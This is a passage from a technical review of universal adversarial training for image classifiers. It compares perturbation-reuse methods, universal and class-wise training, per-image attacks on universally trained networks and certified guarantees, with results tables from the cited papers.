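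ATTA-1 took about a fifth of the time of free training and was three points more robust under this attack, with about the same clean accuracy. It must store a second copy of the training set, which is easy for CIFAR-10 but harder for ImageNet. Its advantage was smaller on ImageNet. At ε = 2/255, ATTA-2 reached 43.5% under PGD-100, compared with the 43.4% that Shafahi and colleagues reported for free training with m = 4. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 60.7% compared with 64.4%. ATTA-2 took 97 hours on a single 2080 Ti card, while free training took about 50 hours on four P100s.

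Reusing perturbations has since spread beyond image classifiers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method for analysing a language model's weights that trains against an adversary. The method keeps one set of adversarial variables across all batches and improves them by three steps on each batch. The paper calls this efficient but "not principled", because training might trap the adversary at a poor solution, which would make a low adversarial loss uninformative. For evaluation, the method therefore starts a new adversary on every batch and gives it more steps.

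## How does universal adversarial training work, and what does it gain?

Universal adversarial training uses a single perturbation for all images. Free training and ATTA also save computation by reusing perturbations, but they still tailor them to each image. Universal training needs only one or two forward-backward passes per weight update and reduces clean accuracy less than multi-step training does. However, it defends mainly against attackers who must choose the perturbation before seeing the image.

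Such attackers are plausible. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, give the example of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which adds the same pattern to every picture.

### Building a perturbation image by image

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a perturbation δ that stays within the budget and changes the network's prediction on at least a chosen share r of images:

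$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr_x\big[f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big]\ge r$$

Here f(x) is the class that the network predicts for image x. Their algorithm starts with δ at zero and builds it up like this:

1. Take the next image and add the current δ to it.
2. If this already changes the predicted class, move on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change that alters the prediction. They used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear to estimate the shortest route into another class.
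4. Add this extra change to δ and clip the result back into the budget.
5. Keep going through the images until δ fools the required share of them.

Perturbations built from 10,000 ImageNet training images with a budget of 10/255 changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of predictions on new images across six networks. A perturbation built from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of one network's predictions. The perturbations also carried over between networks. One built on VGG-19, a 19-layer network, changed more than 53% of the predictions of each of the other five.

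The network mostly assigned the altered images to a few dominant classes, although the algorithm doesn't target any class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so shifting different images in the same direction often moves them into one of those regions.

They also tried defending a network by computing ten universal perturbations for it, then training it for five more epochs with one of the ten added to about half of the images. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network still changed 76.2% of its predictions, compared with 93.7% before. Mummadi and colleagues think the network probably overfitted to the fixed set of perturbations. Computing a new perturbation as the weights change would remedy this, but the algorithm is much too slow to run at every update.

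### A faster attack with a capped loss

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replaced the image-by-image search with gradient steps on whole batches. Their attack maximises the average loss over N training images, with the loss on each image capped at β:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\big\{L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i),\ \beta\big\}$$

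Each step draws a batch, computes the average gradient with respect to δ, moves δ in the direction of its sign, and clips it.

The loss is capped because the usual loss has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation raises the loss on one image out of ten to 40 and leaves the other nine at 0.1, while another raises the loss on eight images to 4 and leaves two at 0.1. The average losses are 4.09 and 3.22, so an uncapped search would choose the first perturbation, even though it fools only one image and the second fools eight. With a cap of β = 9, the averages become 0.99 and 3.22, so the search would choose the second. An image that reaches the cap also stops contributing to the gradient, so the search shifts to images that the perturbation doesn't fool yet.

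Shafahi and colleagues found that capping the loss at β = 9 gave a stronger attack on an ImageNet network than leaving it uncapped. At a loss of 9, the network gives the correct class a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Mummadi and colleagues independently added a much lower cap to their own method, so that the attack gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct class below 0.2.

Shafahi and colleagues compared the two attacks on ImageNet at ε = 10/255, allowing each one ten passes over the same 5,000 training images:

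| | Inception-v1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy under the DeepFool-based attack | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy under the gradient attack | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time for the DeepFool-based attack | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time for the gradient attack | 482 s | 953 s |

The main gain from the gradient attack is speed. It was about 20 times faster on one network and 6 times faster on the other. It was also stronger here, but this may be due to the limit of ten passes and 5,000 images. With twice as many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had changed nearly 80% of the predictions on the same two designs, which probably leaves accuracy about as low as the gradient attack does.

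The type of gradient step also matters. On a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy, a perturbation built with plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.6%. Perturbations built with the sign of the gradient, or with either of two other common update rules, reduced it to between 13% and 14%.

### Moving the maximum outside the average

The min-max objective for universal training differs from the per-image one only in the order of two operations:

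$$\text{per-image:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

$$\text{universal:}\quad \min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big]$$

In the per-image objective, the maximum over δ is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate δ for every image. Moving the maximum outside the average gives the universal objective, which uses one δ for the whole training set.

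This makes δ much like another set of weights. For both δ and θ, the average gradient over a batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the images, so the trainer can take one step down in θ and one step up in δ on each batch. The next batch starts from the updated δ, so training doesn't need an inner loop to solve the maximization before each weight update.

Shafahi and colleagues report that earlier researchers considered this kind of training infeasible because they assumed that each weight update would need a universal perturbation built from scratch. The universal problem is harder in one sense, because the universal maximum ties all the images together, while the per-image maximum splits into separate small problems, as Xu and Singh (2024) point out in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*. But training doesn't need an exact solution if δ can follow the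 slowly changing weights.

The universal objective also describes a weaker attacker. Mummadi and colleagues show that, for any network,

$$\text{average clean loss}\ \le\ \text{worst universal loss}\ \le\ \text{average worst per-image loss}$$

The left inequality holds because the attacker could choose a perturbation of zero. The right one holds because a per-image attacker could use the best universal perturbation on every image, and can usually do better. A network that withstands every per-image perturbation within a budget therefore withstands every universal one, but the reverse isn't true, and per-image attacks are still very effective against universally trained networks.

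### The alternating and simultaneous algorithms

The main algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues alternates between the weights and the perturbation:

1. Draw a batch and add the current δ to every image in it.
2. Run the batch forward and back, and update the weights.
3. Run the batch, still with δ added, through the updated network to get the average gradient for δ.
4. Move δ by the full budget ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip it.
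5. Draw the next batch and keep δ.

This takes two passes per weight update, a quarter of what PGD-7 training needs.

The steps are as large as the budget, so a few batches can change δ completely. For this reason, Shafahi and colleagues note that "mini-batch universal" would be a more accurate name for it. They also tried smaller steps, proportional to the gradient, but these barely changed the network's accuracy on the batch. Training against such a weak attack is almost the same as ordinary training, and the resulting network was less robust.

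The faster version computes both gradients in the same backward pass, then updates θ and δ at the same time. Like free training, it takes one pass per update, but it doesn't need to replay batches because δ is meant to work on the next batch as well. Its training data is therefore as varied as in ordinary training.

### Results against universal attacks

Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and attacked each version with universal perturbations:

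| Training | Passes per update | Clean | Under a universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| On FGSM examples | 2 | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| On PGD-7 examples | 8 | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Universal, alternating | 2 | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, low-cost | 1 | 93.5% | 86.1% |

The alternating version beats PGD-7 training by 5.7 points under universal attack, with a quarter of the passes. The lead comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy. The attack lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only about one point, compared with 1.7 points for the universally trained one. PGD training gives almost complete protection against these universal attacks, but it lowers accuracy on all images to provide a stronger kind of robustness. Universal training is the better choice when a network needs to withstand only universal perturbations.

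The low-cost version loses 7.4 points under attack. Shafahi and colleagues had expected the order of the two updates to make little difference, because the perturbation hardly depends on particular images. On CIFAR-10 they call the loss of robustness slight. On ImageNet it is harder to dismiss. They trained AlexNet, an early and fairly small ImageNet network, with a budget of 10/255:

| Training | Clean | Under a universal attack |
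|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal, alternating | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Universal, low-cost | 48.4% | 28.3% |

Halving the number of passes lowered robust accuracy by nearly 14 points here. Both versions also lost seven or eight points of clean accuracy, far more than on CIFAR-10. Still, the low-cost version raised robust accuracy about sevenfold from the very low level of ordinary training, with no additional passes. The table has no row for PGD training because, according to Shafahi and colleagues, no ImageNet network could then resist untargeted per-image attacks with such a large budget.

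They also trained a 101-layer network and report 74.4% accuracy, but they don't make clear whether they measured this with or without an attack.

### Shared adversarial training

Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated once per batch could keep up with the changing weights. Their alternative, shared adversarial training, computes new perturbations for every batch and applies each one to a group of images.

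The method splits a batch of d images into groups of s images, where s is the sharedness. It runs PGD once for each group, using the average capped loss over the group, and trains on the perturbed images. With s = 1, this is multi-step adversarial training. With s = d, the whole batch shares a single perturbation.

Write R(s) for the worst-case loss when groups of s images must share. If two groups merge, the attacker loses the freedom to treat them differently, so the worst-case loss can only fall or stay the same. This gives a chain of bounds:

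$$R(1)\ \ge\ R(2)\ \ge\ R(4)\ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ R(d)\ \ge\ \text{worst universal loss}$$

Multi-step training lowers R(1), which may be far above the universal loss. Raising s brings the training objective closer to the universal loss, provided that PGD finds a nearly worst-case perturbation for each group. A group's perturbation may still work poorly on other images, because it is optimized only for the s known images in that group.

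Universal adversarial training preserves more clean accuracy than multi-step training but takes as long. With the same number of attack steps, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 189 seconds for both. The defence of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took 3,118 seconds per epoch and gave worse results.

Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness by searching for the smallest budget at which a universal perturbation makes the network misclassify 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network with 93.3% clean accuracy failed at a budget of 14.9 on the 0 to 255 scale. Shared training with s = 64 raised this to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, or to 44.1 with clean accuracy of about 90%. Multi-step training came within about 5 of these budgets at the same clean accuracy, so sharing made a modest difference.

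The gain was also modest on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. At about 75% clean accuracy, shared and multi-step training failed at nearly the same budget, roughly 20. At 72.7% clean accuracy, shared training withstood attacks up to a budget of 25.6, compared with 23.9 for multi-step training at slightly lower clean accuracy.

Sharing helped much more in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Mummadi and colleagues tuned both methods to lose about the same amount of performance on unaltered scenes. They then searched for a universal perturbation that would make the network output the same chosen false scene for every image. This required a perturbation budget of 19.9 for the undefended network, 62.5 after multi-step training, and 111.7 after shared training. A perturbation of that last size is plainly visible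 and contains recognisable shapes from the false scene.

### One perturbation per class

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* that a universal perturbation doesn't harm all classes equally. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, one perturbation lowered accuracy on every class except birds. A perturbation that pushes most images towards one class provides little adversarial training on images already in that class.

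Their remedy keeps one perturbation for each class and adds it to the training images of that class. The trainer computes the gradients for the weights and for all the perturbations in the same pass, so the method needs no more passes than the low-cost algorithm. They also wrote their own version of basic universal training, since its code was not public, and compared the methods on a wide network at ε = 8/255:

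| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 under a universal attack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 under a universal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 20.2% | 81.9% | 5.4% |
| PGD-7 | 86.8% | 86.1% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| Universal | 94.4% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| Class-wise universal | 94.9% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 74.0% |

On CIFAR-10 the attack lowers the class-wise network's accuracy by only 0.1 points. Benz and colleagues also compare their 94.8% with the 91.8% that Shafahi and colleagues reported, but the two teams used different attacks, so the comparison within the table is more reliable. The attack Benz and colleagues used may be weaker, since it left an undefended network with 20.2% accuracy, compared with 9.2% in the earlier work.

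On ten ImageNet classes, class-wise training raised robust accuracy from 81.3% to 90.4% and clean accuracy from 89.0% to 91.0%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were largest for classes that basic universal training had left vulnerable, such as birds, cats, deer and dogs.

Training with a separate pattern for each class produces a network that does well on both clean images and universal attacks, which suggests that it avoids the label leaking seen in FGSM training. Clean test images contain no pattern, and a universal attack adds the same one to every class, so a network that relied on the patterns to identify classes would do badly on both tests.

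### How far to trust these figures

Every robust accuracy above depends on how good a universal perturbation the attack found. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) give a reason for caution in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*. They studied patches, which replace part of an image instead of changing every pixel slightly, and which covered about 14% of each Tiny-ImageNet picture in their study.

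A network with basic universal training kept 41% accuracy when the attack started from a random patch, but only 9% when it started from a piece of a real image. The network had learned to resist the kind of patch its own training produced. Metzen and colleagues did not tune the step size of universal training extensively, and robustness to patches may differ from robustness to small changes across the whole image. Even so, the result suggests that training against a single evolving perturbation can miss others.

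Meta adversarial training keeps a collection of 1,000 patches that start as pieces of training images. For each image, it picks the most damaging of five randomly drawn patches, improves it by five gradient steps, and trains on the result. It then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one. Each patch has its own target class, which keeps the patches from all exploiting the same weakness.

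The network had 59% accuracy on clean images and 53% against the strongest of four attacks. With one gradient step instead of five, it still had 45% accuracy under attack, so the variety of patches seems to matter more than the strength of each attack. Training took about two days on one V100 card, roughly an hour more than multi-step training and over four times as long as ordinary training.

Xu and Singh calculated a guaranteed minimum accuracy on CIFAR-10 against any perturbation within ε = 8/255 that is shared by a group of five images. The guarantee was 0.87% for a network trained with basic universal training and 1.51% for one trained with the class-wise version, although both networks scored above 90% against actual universal attacks.

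These figures are low because the calculation is too loose for networks that weren't trained with it in mind, so they don't show that far stronger attacks exist. The guarantee for a PGD-trained network was 0.0%, yet such a network classifies nearly half of all images correctly under strong per-image attacks. Xu and Singh's own method trains on each image against small regions around perturbations computed for other images in the batch. It raises the guarantee to 39.9%, but its clean accuracy is only 63.1%, some 30 points below that of universal training.

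### Shared perturbations for ordinary accuracy

Shared perturbations also have uses beyond defending against universal attacks. Some researchers use them as starting points for single-step training. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compute a universal transformation once, before training, and use it to produce a different perturbation for each image, which avoids generating adversarial examples during training.

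In *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023), Chiang, Zhou and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary images and on images that differ naturally from the training data, rather than to defend against attackers. They used vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate to each other.

An existing method, pyramid adversarial training, already improved these networks by adding perturbations at several scales. At the finest scale every pixel has its own value, while at the coarser scales whole tiles of 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 pixels share one. The full perturbation is a weighted sum:

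$$\delta=\sum_{s\in\{32,\,16,\,1\}} m_s\,\mathrm{clip}(\delta_s)$$

The weights m are 20, 10 and 1, so large tiles can change much more than single pixels. The brightness of a whole region can change a lot without altering what the picture shows.

The existing method computes a separate pyramid for each image. With five attack steps it costs about seven times as much as ordinary training, five passes for the attack and two for training on both the clean and the altered image. Chiang and colleagues used one pyramid for the whole dataset instead:

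$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]$$

The factor λ sets how much the altered images count. The training pass also provides the gradient for δ, as in the low-cost universal algorithm, so only the doubled batch adds computation. The total is about twice that of ordinary training.

They trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs, using eight A100 cards. They tested it with weak data augmentation (random crops and flips) and with strong augmentation, which also distorts and blends images:

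| Training | Hours | Clean, weak augmentation | Clean, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7 | 72.90% | 79.85% |
| Per-image pyramid, 1 step | 36.5 | 73.52% | 79.46% |
| Per-image pyramid, 3 steps | 61.8 | 74.68% | 80.19% |
| Per-image pyramid, 5 steps | 88.9 | 74.18% | 80.10% |
| Universal pyramid | 26.6 | 74.57% | 80.28% |
| Universal pyramid, shrinking budget | 26.6 | 74.87% | 80.15% |

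The best gains over ordinary training were 1.97 points with weak augmentation and 0.44 with strong augmentation. The universal version matched or slightly beat the per-image one and took 70% less time than five-step per-image training. The 0.44-point gain is small for twice the training time, and Chiang and colleagues chose the budget without a separate validation set. But all six budgets they tried gave some improvement, and the gain was about the same on another set of test images.

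The results on unusual images favour the slower method. Chiang and colleagues tested the networks trained with strong augmentation on five variants of ImageNet:

| Test images | Ordinary | Universal pyramid, ε = 12/255 | Per-image pyramid, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted by noise, blur and the like (error, lower is better) | 42.2% | 40.4% | 38.8% |
| Natural photographs that networks find difficult | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% |
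| Artistic renditions | 33.7% | 37.1% | 38.6% |
| Sketches | 15.1% | 17.4% | 17.8% |
| Photographs with altered textures | 17.1% | 19.5% | 21.2% |

Universal adversarial training improved on ordinary training in all five tests, but the per-image version improved more. The universal version achieved most of the per-image version's gain on sketches, but only about a quarter on difficult photographs.

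Both the pyramid and the clean images are necessary to improve accuracy. With strong augmentation, universal training on single-pixel perturbations gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training at every budget tested, even with clean images included. Universal pyramid training without the clean images lowered accuracy to 78.1%. The shared perturbation also caused far fewer errors during training than per-image perturbations, despite its larger budget, so a strong attack doesn't seem necessary to improve accuracy.

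## What still breaks a network trained against universal perturbations?

A network trained against universal perturbations is still vulnerable mainly to per-image attacks. The CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues trained this way is 91.8% accurate under a universal attack, but only 17.2% accurate when the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image with the same budget of 8/255. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker sees the image before choosing the perturbation. Universal attacks have also improved since these tests, and the guaranteed accuracy against them is far below the accuracy measured under attack.

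### Robustness carries over in one direction only

Take a network f and a budget ε, and write down its accuracy under the worst attack of each kind:

$$A_{\text{image}}=\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big],\qquad A_{\text{universal}}=\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

A per-image attacker can always use the worst universal perturbation on every image, so A_universal is at least A_image.

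The converse fails because two images can each have a perturbation that fools the network even when no single perturbation fools it on both (Banerjee and Singh, 2024, *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*). For example, a network might classify one-pixel images as A when the pixel's value is positive and B when it is negative. Suppose one image has value 1 and belongs to A, the other has value -1 and belongs to B, and the perturbation budget is 2. Subtracting 2 fools the network on the first image, and adding 2 fools it on the second. But a shared perturbation moves both values in the same direction, so pushing one image across zero pushes the other further from it. A_image is therefore 0%, while A_universal is 50%.

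The inequality concerns true worst cases at equal budgets, and it doesn't tell us how far apart the two accuracies are.

### Per-image attacks on universally trained networks

Shafahi and colleagues ran three per-image attacks on their CIFAR-10 networks, all at ε = 8/255. One, R-FGSM, takes a random step before the gradient step, and another, PGD-20, used steps of size 2.

| Training | Universal attack | R-FGSM | FGSM | PGD-20 |
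|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2% | 7.3% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| On FGSM examples | 51.0% | 90.2% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| On R-FGSM examples | 57.0% | 96.1% | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| On PGD-7 examples | 86.1% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 91.8% | 48.6% | 37.3% | 17.2% |

Under PGD-20, the universally trained network misclassifies about five in six images. It still does better than networks trained on FGSM or R-FGSM examples, which misclassify every image and also need two passes per weight update during training.

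One likely reason the figure isn't zero is that universal training prevents label leaking, because a perturbation shared by 128 images from different classes reveals nothing about any one image's label.

The size of the perturbation's updates also seems to matter. When Shafahi and colleagues updated the shared perturbation with Adam, a common optimiser, the network was 91.6% accurate under a universal attack, practically the same as before, but only 2.57% accurate under PGD-20. So a network can resist universal attacks without resisting per-image ones. The sign update, which takes full-budget steps, raised the errors on the current batch more than Adam did. Training this way is probably closer to per-image training than the name "universal" implies, because the perturbation changes rapidly to fit the latest images.

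Some of this robustness looks genuine. Adversarial examples made on other networks left the universally trained one at least 70.4% accurate, so an attacker still does much better using its own gradients. Shafahi and colleagues also attacked ten test images with a much larger budget of 30. On the ordinary network, many of the altered images looked like the originals with noise added, while on the universally trained network they often showed recognisable features of another class, as researchers had previously seen with PGD-trained networks.

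But 17.2% is only an upper bound on the network's worst-case accuracy, and probably a loose one. Going from one attack step to twenty cuts the universally trained network's accuracy by more than half, from 37.3% to 17.2%, whereas the PGD-trained network loses less than a fifth of its accuracy. This suggests that the universally trained network's gradient changes more within the perturbation budget, which makes extra steps more useful to the attacker. Twenty steps of size 2 can cross the permitted range two and a half times, so the attack can move far enough. But a single run can still end at a poor local maximum, and random restarts or smaller steps would give the attacker more chances. It wouldn't be surprising if such attacks cut accuracy to single digits, but Shafahi and colleagues didn't report testing them.

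### What a per-image attacker can do that a universal one can't

A network can be more robust than another to universal perturbations but less robust to per-image ones. Mummadi and colleagues also attacked their street-scene networks one image at a time to find the smallest budget that made the network output a chosen false scene on 95% of pixels. The attack needed a budget of 11 after multi-step training but only 5.9 after shared training, even though shared training had used a larger budget (30 instead of 8). Shared training gave more protection against an untargeted universal attack, which needed a budget of 47.8, compared with 25 after multi-step training and 8.5 for the undefended network.

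They suggest an explanation based on the perturbations' appearance. A per-image perturbation can add features of the false scene and erase features of the real one, such as the edges of windowsills. A universal perturbation can't erase edges, because the attacker doesn't know where they will be, so it has to add stronger patterns instead. Shared training mostly teaches the network to ignore added patterns, but a per-image attacker can still weaken the features the network relies on. The illustration uses a single street scene, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

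### When the universal threat model holds

The usual argument for universal training is that many attackers can't compute a perturbation for each image. Mummadi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and weights and has images similar to the ones the perturbation will alter, but not those images themselves. For example, an attacker who puts a sticker on a camera lens has to design it in advance and can't change it when a pedestrian steps into the road.

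The universal threat model doesn't fit an attacker who supplies the image. Someone uploading a picture to a content filter has the file and as much time as they like, so if they also have a copy of the network, they can run PGD for thousands of steps. Xu and Singh consider universal attacks the more realistic threat in general, but warn that defending only against them could give a false sense of security where per-image attacks are feasible.

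An intermediate case is an attacker who has broken into the software between a camera and a network. This attacker sees each picture before the network does, but may have only milliseconds to alter it. That rules out a long attack, but FGSM needs just one forward-backward pass, which is enough to reduce the universally trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 37.3%.

An attacker could also prepare one perturbation per class and apply the one that matches the image. Benz and colleagues found that such perturbations cut an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to around 10% or less on every class. They consider this attack impractical because the true class is unknown when the network is in use. That is right for the sticker, but an attacker who can see the image usually knows its class. They didn't report how well their hardened networks withstand this attack.

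A second argument for universal training concerns the perturbation budget. Universal attacks on ImageNet typically use ε = 10/255, while a per-image attack often seriously damages an ordinary network at 2/255. No ImageNet network at the time could resist per-image attacks at 10/255, so Shafahi and colleagues treat universal training as the practical choice.

Results from Mummadi and colleagues suggest this is more a question of clean accuracy. On their 200-class subset of ImageNet, a network given multi-step training with a budget of 10 withstood universal attacks up to a budget of 27.9. That is slightly better than the 25.6 for shared training at the same budget, but clean accuracy was nine points lower, at 63.5%. They didn't test whether the multi-step network also resisted per-image attacks that large.

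The budget argument also concerns only what training can achieve. If an attacker can see the image and change each pixel by 10, the attack is no less likely because it is hard to defend against.

### Newer universal attacks

The robust accuracies above depend on universal attacks from 2018, and those of Benz and colleagues on one from 2020. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, describe a stronger one. Earlier attacks raise the loss of a network with fixed weights. The new attack repeatedly adjusts the weights and the images to make classification easier, then looks for a perturbation that works anyway:

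$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta_i^*,\,x_i^*+\delta,\,y_i),\qquad(\theta_i^*,x_i^*)=\arg\min_{\substack{\|\theta'-\theta\|_2\le\rho\\ \|x'-x_i\|_2\le r}}L(\theta',x',y_i)$$

Here y is the class that the original network predicts, and ρ and r limit how far the weights and images can move. For each batch, the attack does the following:

1. Copy the original network and take ten gradient steps on the weights that lower the loss on the unaltered images.
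2. Take ten steps on the images that lower the loss of the adjusted network.
3. Add δ to the adjusted images, compute the gradient through the adjusted network, and update δ to raise the loss.
4. Clip δ to the budget, discard the adjusted weights and images, and draw the next batch.

The limits ρ and r start small and grow over 20 epochs, so training starts with networks that are easy for δ to fool. Training δ against many slightly different networks should keep it from overfitting to one set of weights or one small collection of images.

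Zhang and colleagues measured the fooling ratio, the share of predictions that change, on 50,000 ImageNet images at ε = 10/255. They compared their attack with the gradient attack of Shafahi and colleagues, building the perturbations from either 10,000 or 500 images:

| Network | Earlier attack, 10,000 images | Dynamic attack, 10,000 images | Earlier attack, 500 images | Dynamic attack, 500 images |
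|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.3% | 97.2% | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 86.1% | 93.3% | 55.4% | 88.1% |
| VGG-16 | 92.8% | 98.4% | 73.1% | 96.8% |
| VGG-19 | 92.9% | 97.8% | 65.5% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 90.3% | 92.9% | 18.9% | 83.9% |

With plenty of images, the gain is between one and seven points. With 500 images it is much larger, so the main advance is that an attacker needs less data. Computing the perturbation takes about five times as long on VGG-16 (2 hours 21 minutes instead of 28 minutes), but this hardly matters because the attacker computes it once and can reuse it indefinitely.

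All of these networks had ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues also tested three defences that try to clean the image before it reaches the network. The average fooling ratio was 80.1% with JPEG compression, 50.9% with a network trained to remove perturbations, and 39.7% with DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model. Against the last two, the new attack beat the earlier one by less than two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack adversarially trained networks, so the effect on networks trained against universal perturbations is unknown.

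Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, ran three attacks from 2020 to 2022 on universally trained networks, with a budget of 16/255. Accuracy fell by at most 0.17 points. But it fell by only 0.41 points on a network with no defence, so the test provides little evidence about the value of the training. The results table also names CIFAR-10 as the dataset, which seems inconsistent with a clean accuracy of 99%. That figure would be normal for MNIST's handwritten digits.

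The modest gains with 10,000 images suggest that the dynamic attack wouldn't severely reduce a universally trained network's accuracy. But this is a guess, because Metzen and colleagues made a patch attack far stronger just by changing its starting point.

### Some classes get less protection

Basic universal training on CIFAR-10 leaves birds, cats, deer and dogs vulnerable, which an average over all classes can hide. When Benz and colleagues trained an 18-layer network this way, its accuracy fell from 93.7% on clean images to 88.5% under a universal attack, a loss of 5.2 points. If those four classes accounted for the whole loss, each would lose 13 points on average.

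Class-wise training raised accuracy under attack to 93.0%, but the same classes remained the weakest. If an attacker only cares about one kind of object, such as pedestrians, the relevant measure is the accuracy on that class.

### What anyone can guarantee

A certificate avoids the question of whether the attack was strong enough. It is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can push accuracy below a certain level. Zeng and colleagues gave the first general method for universal perturbations. They replace each nonlinear operation in the network with straight-line bounds, which yields a lower bound on the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds a wrong one:

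$$\text{margin}_i(\delta)\ \ge\ a_i\cdot\delta+b_i$$

The perturbation δ is the same for every image i, so a solver can search for the δ that makes this bound zero or negative on the most images. Whatever δ the attacker chooses, the network classifies at least as many images correctly as have a positive bound under the solver's δ.

In the one-pixel example, the margins are 1 + δ for the first image and 1 - δ for the second. Either can fall to -1 within the budget, so a per-image certificate guarantees nothing. But the two margins always add up to 2, so at least one is positive, and the universal certificate guarantees 50% accuracy.

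On real networks the improvement is smaller. For two PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks, the universal method guaranteed 46.3% and 54.7% accuracy at ε = 1/255, compared with 43.3% and 51.0% for per-image certification. At 3/255, it guaranteed 33.0% for one network and nothing for the other.

These guarantees apply to the images used in the calculation, which included 100 images at a time in these tests. Zeng and colleagues also derive a statistical guarantee for new images from the same source by subtracting a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. Using 1,000 handwritten digits, they showed with 90% confidence that one network's accuracy exceeds 84.7% under any universal perturbation within a budget of 6/255.

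Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, tightens the calculation. The earlier method set the adjustable slopes of the straight-line bounds separately for each image. RACoon adjusts them for several images together to best prove that no single perturbation fools the network on all of them.

Xu and Singh used RACoon to test CITRUS, their training method. CITRUS trains the network on each image using bounds that cover every point in small regions around the perturbations of the other images in the batch. It leaves out the image's own perturbation because one that fools the network on only a single image isn't universal. Including it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 63.1% to 50.2% and raised guaranteed accuracy only from 39.9% to 40.1%.

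The next table compares CITRUS with whichever per-image certified training method had the highest guarantee against universal perturbations:

| Dataset and budget | CITRUS, clean | CITRUS, guaranteed | Best per-image method, clean | Best per-image method, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 67.0% | 79.8% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.1% | 39.9% | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.6% | 26.3% | 29.0% | 24.7% |

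At 8/255, the per-image method has the better guarantee, and the advantage of CITRUS is nearly 11 points of clean accuracy.

Xu and Singh calculate the worst case for groups of five test images and average the results. This average also limits the damage to the whole test set, because an attacker with one perturbation for all the images can't do more damage than an attacker who picks a new one for every five. At 8/255, the guarantee is therefore that any single perturbation within this budget leaves at least 39.9% of the test images correctly classified.

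Certified training loses the speed that made universal training attractive. CITRUS took almost 20 hours to train a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with one RTX 3090, compared with about four hours for SABR, the per-image method in the middle row. Certifying the test set took another 11 hours.

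## Is single-step training with a random start a better bargain than free training?

Single-step training with a random start, known as FGSM-RS or fast adversarial training, is usually faster than free training. It takes two forward-backward passes per weight update, compared with one for free training, but it needed far fewer updates to reach the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and finished in about a third of the time. Most of the large speedup reported for FGSM-RS came from a shorter training schedule, which speeds up multi-step training too. FGSM-RS is also less reliable from one run to the next.

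### From a carried-over start to a random one

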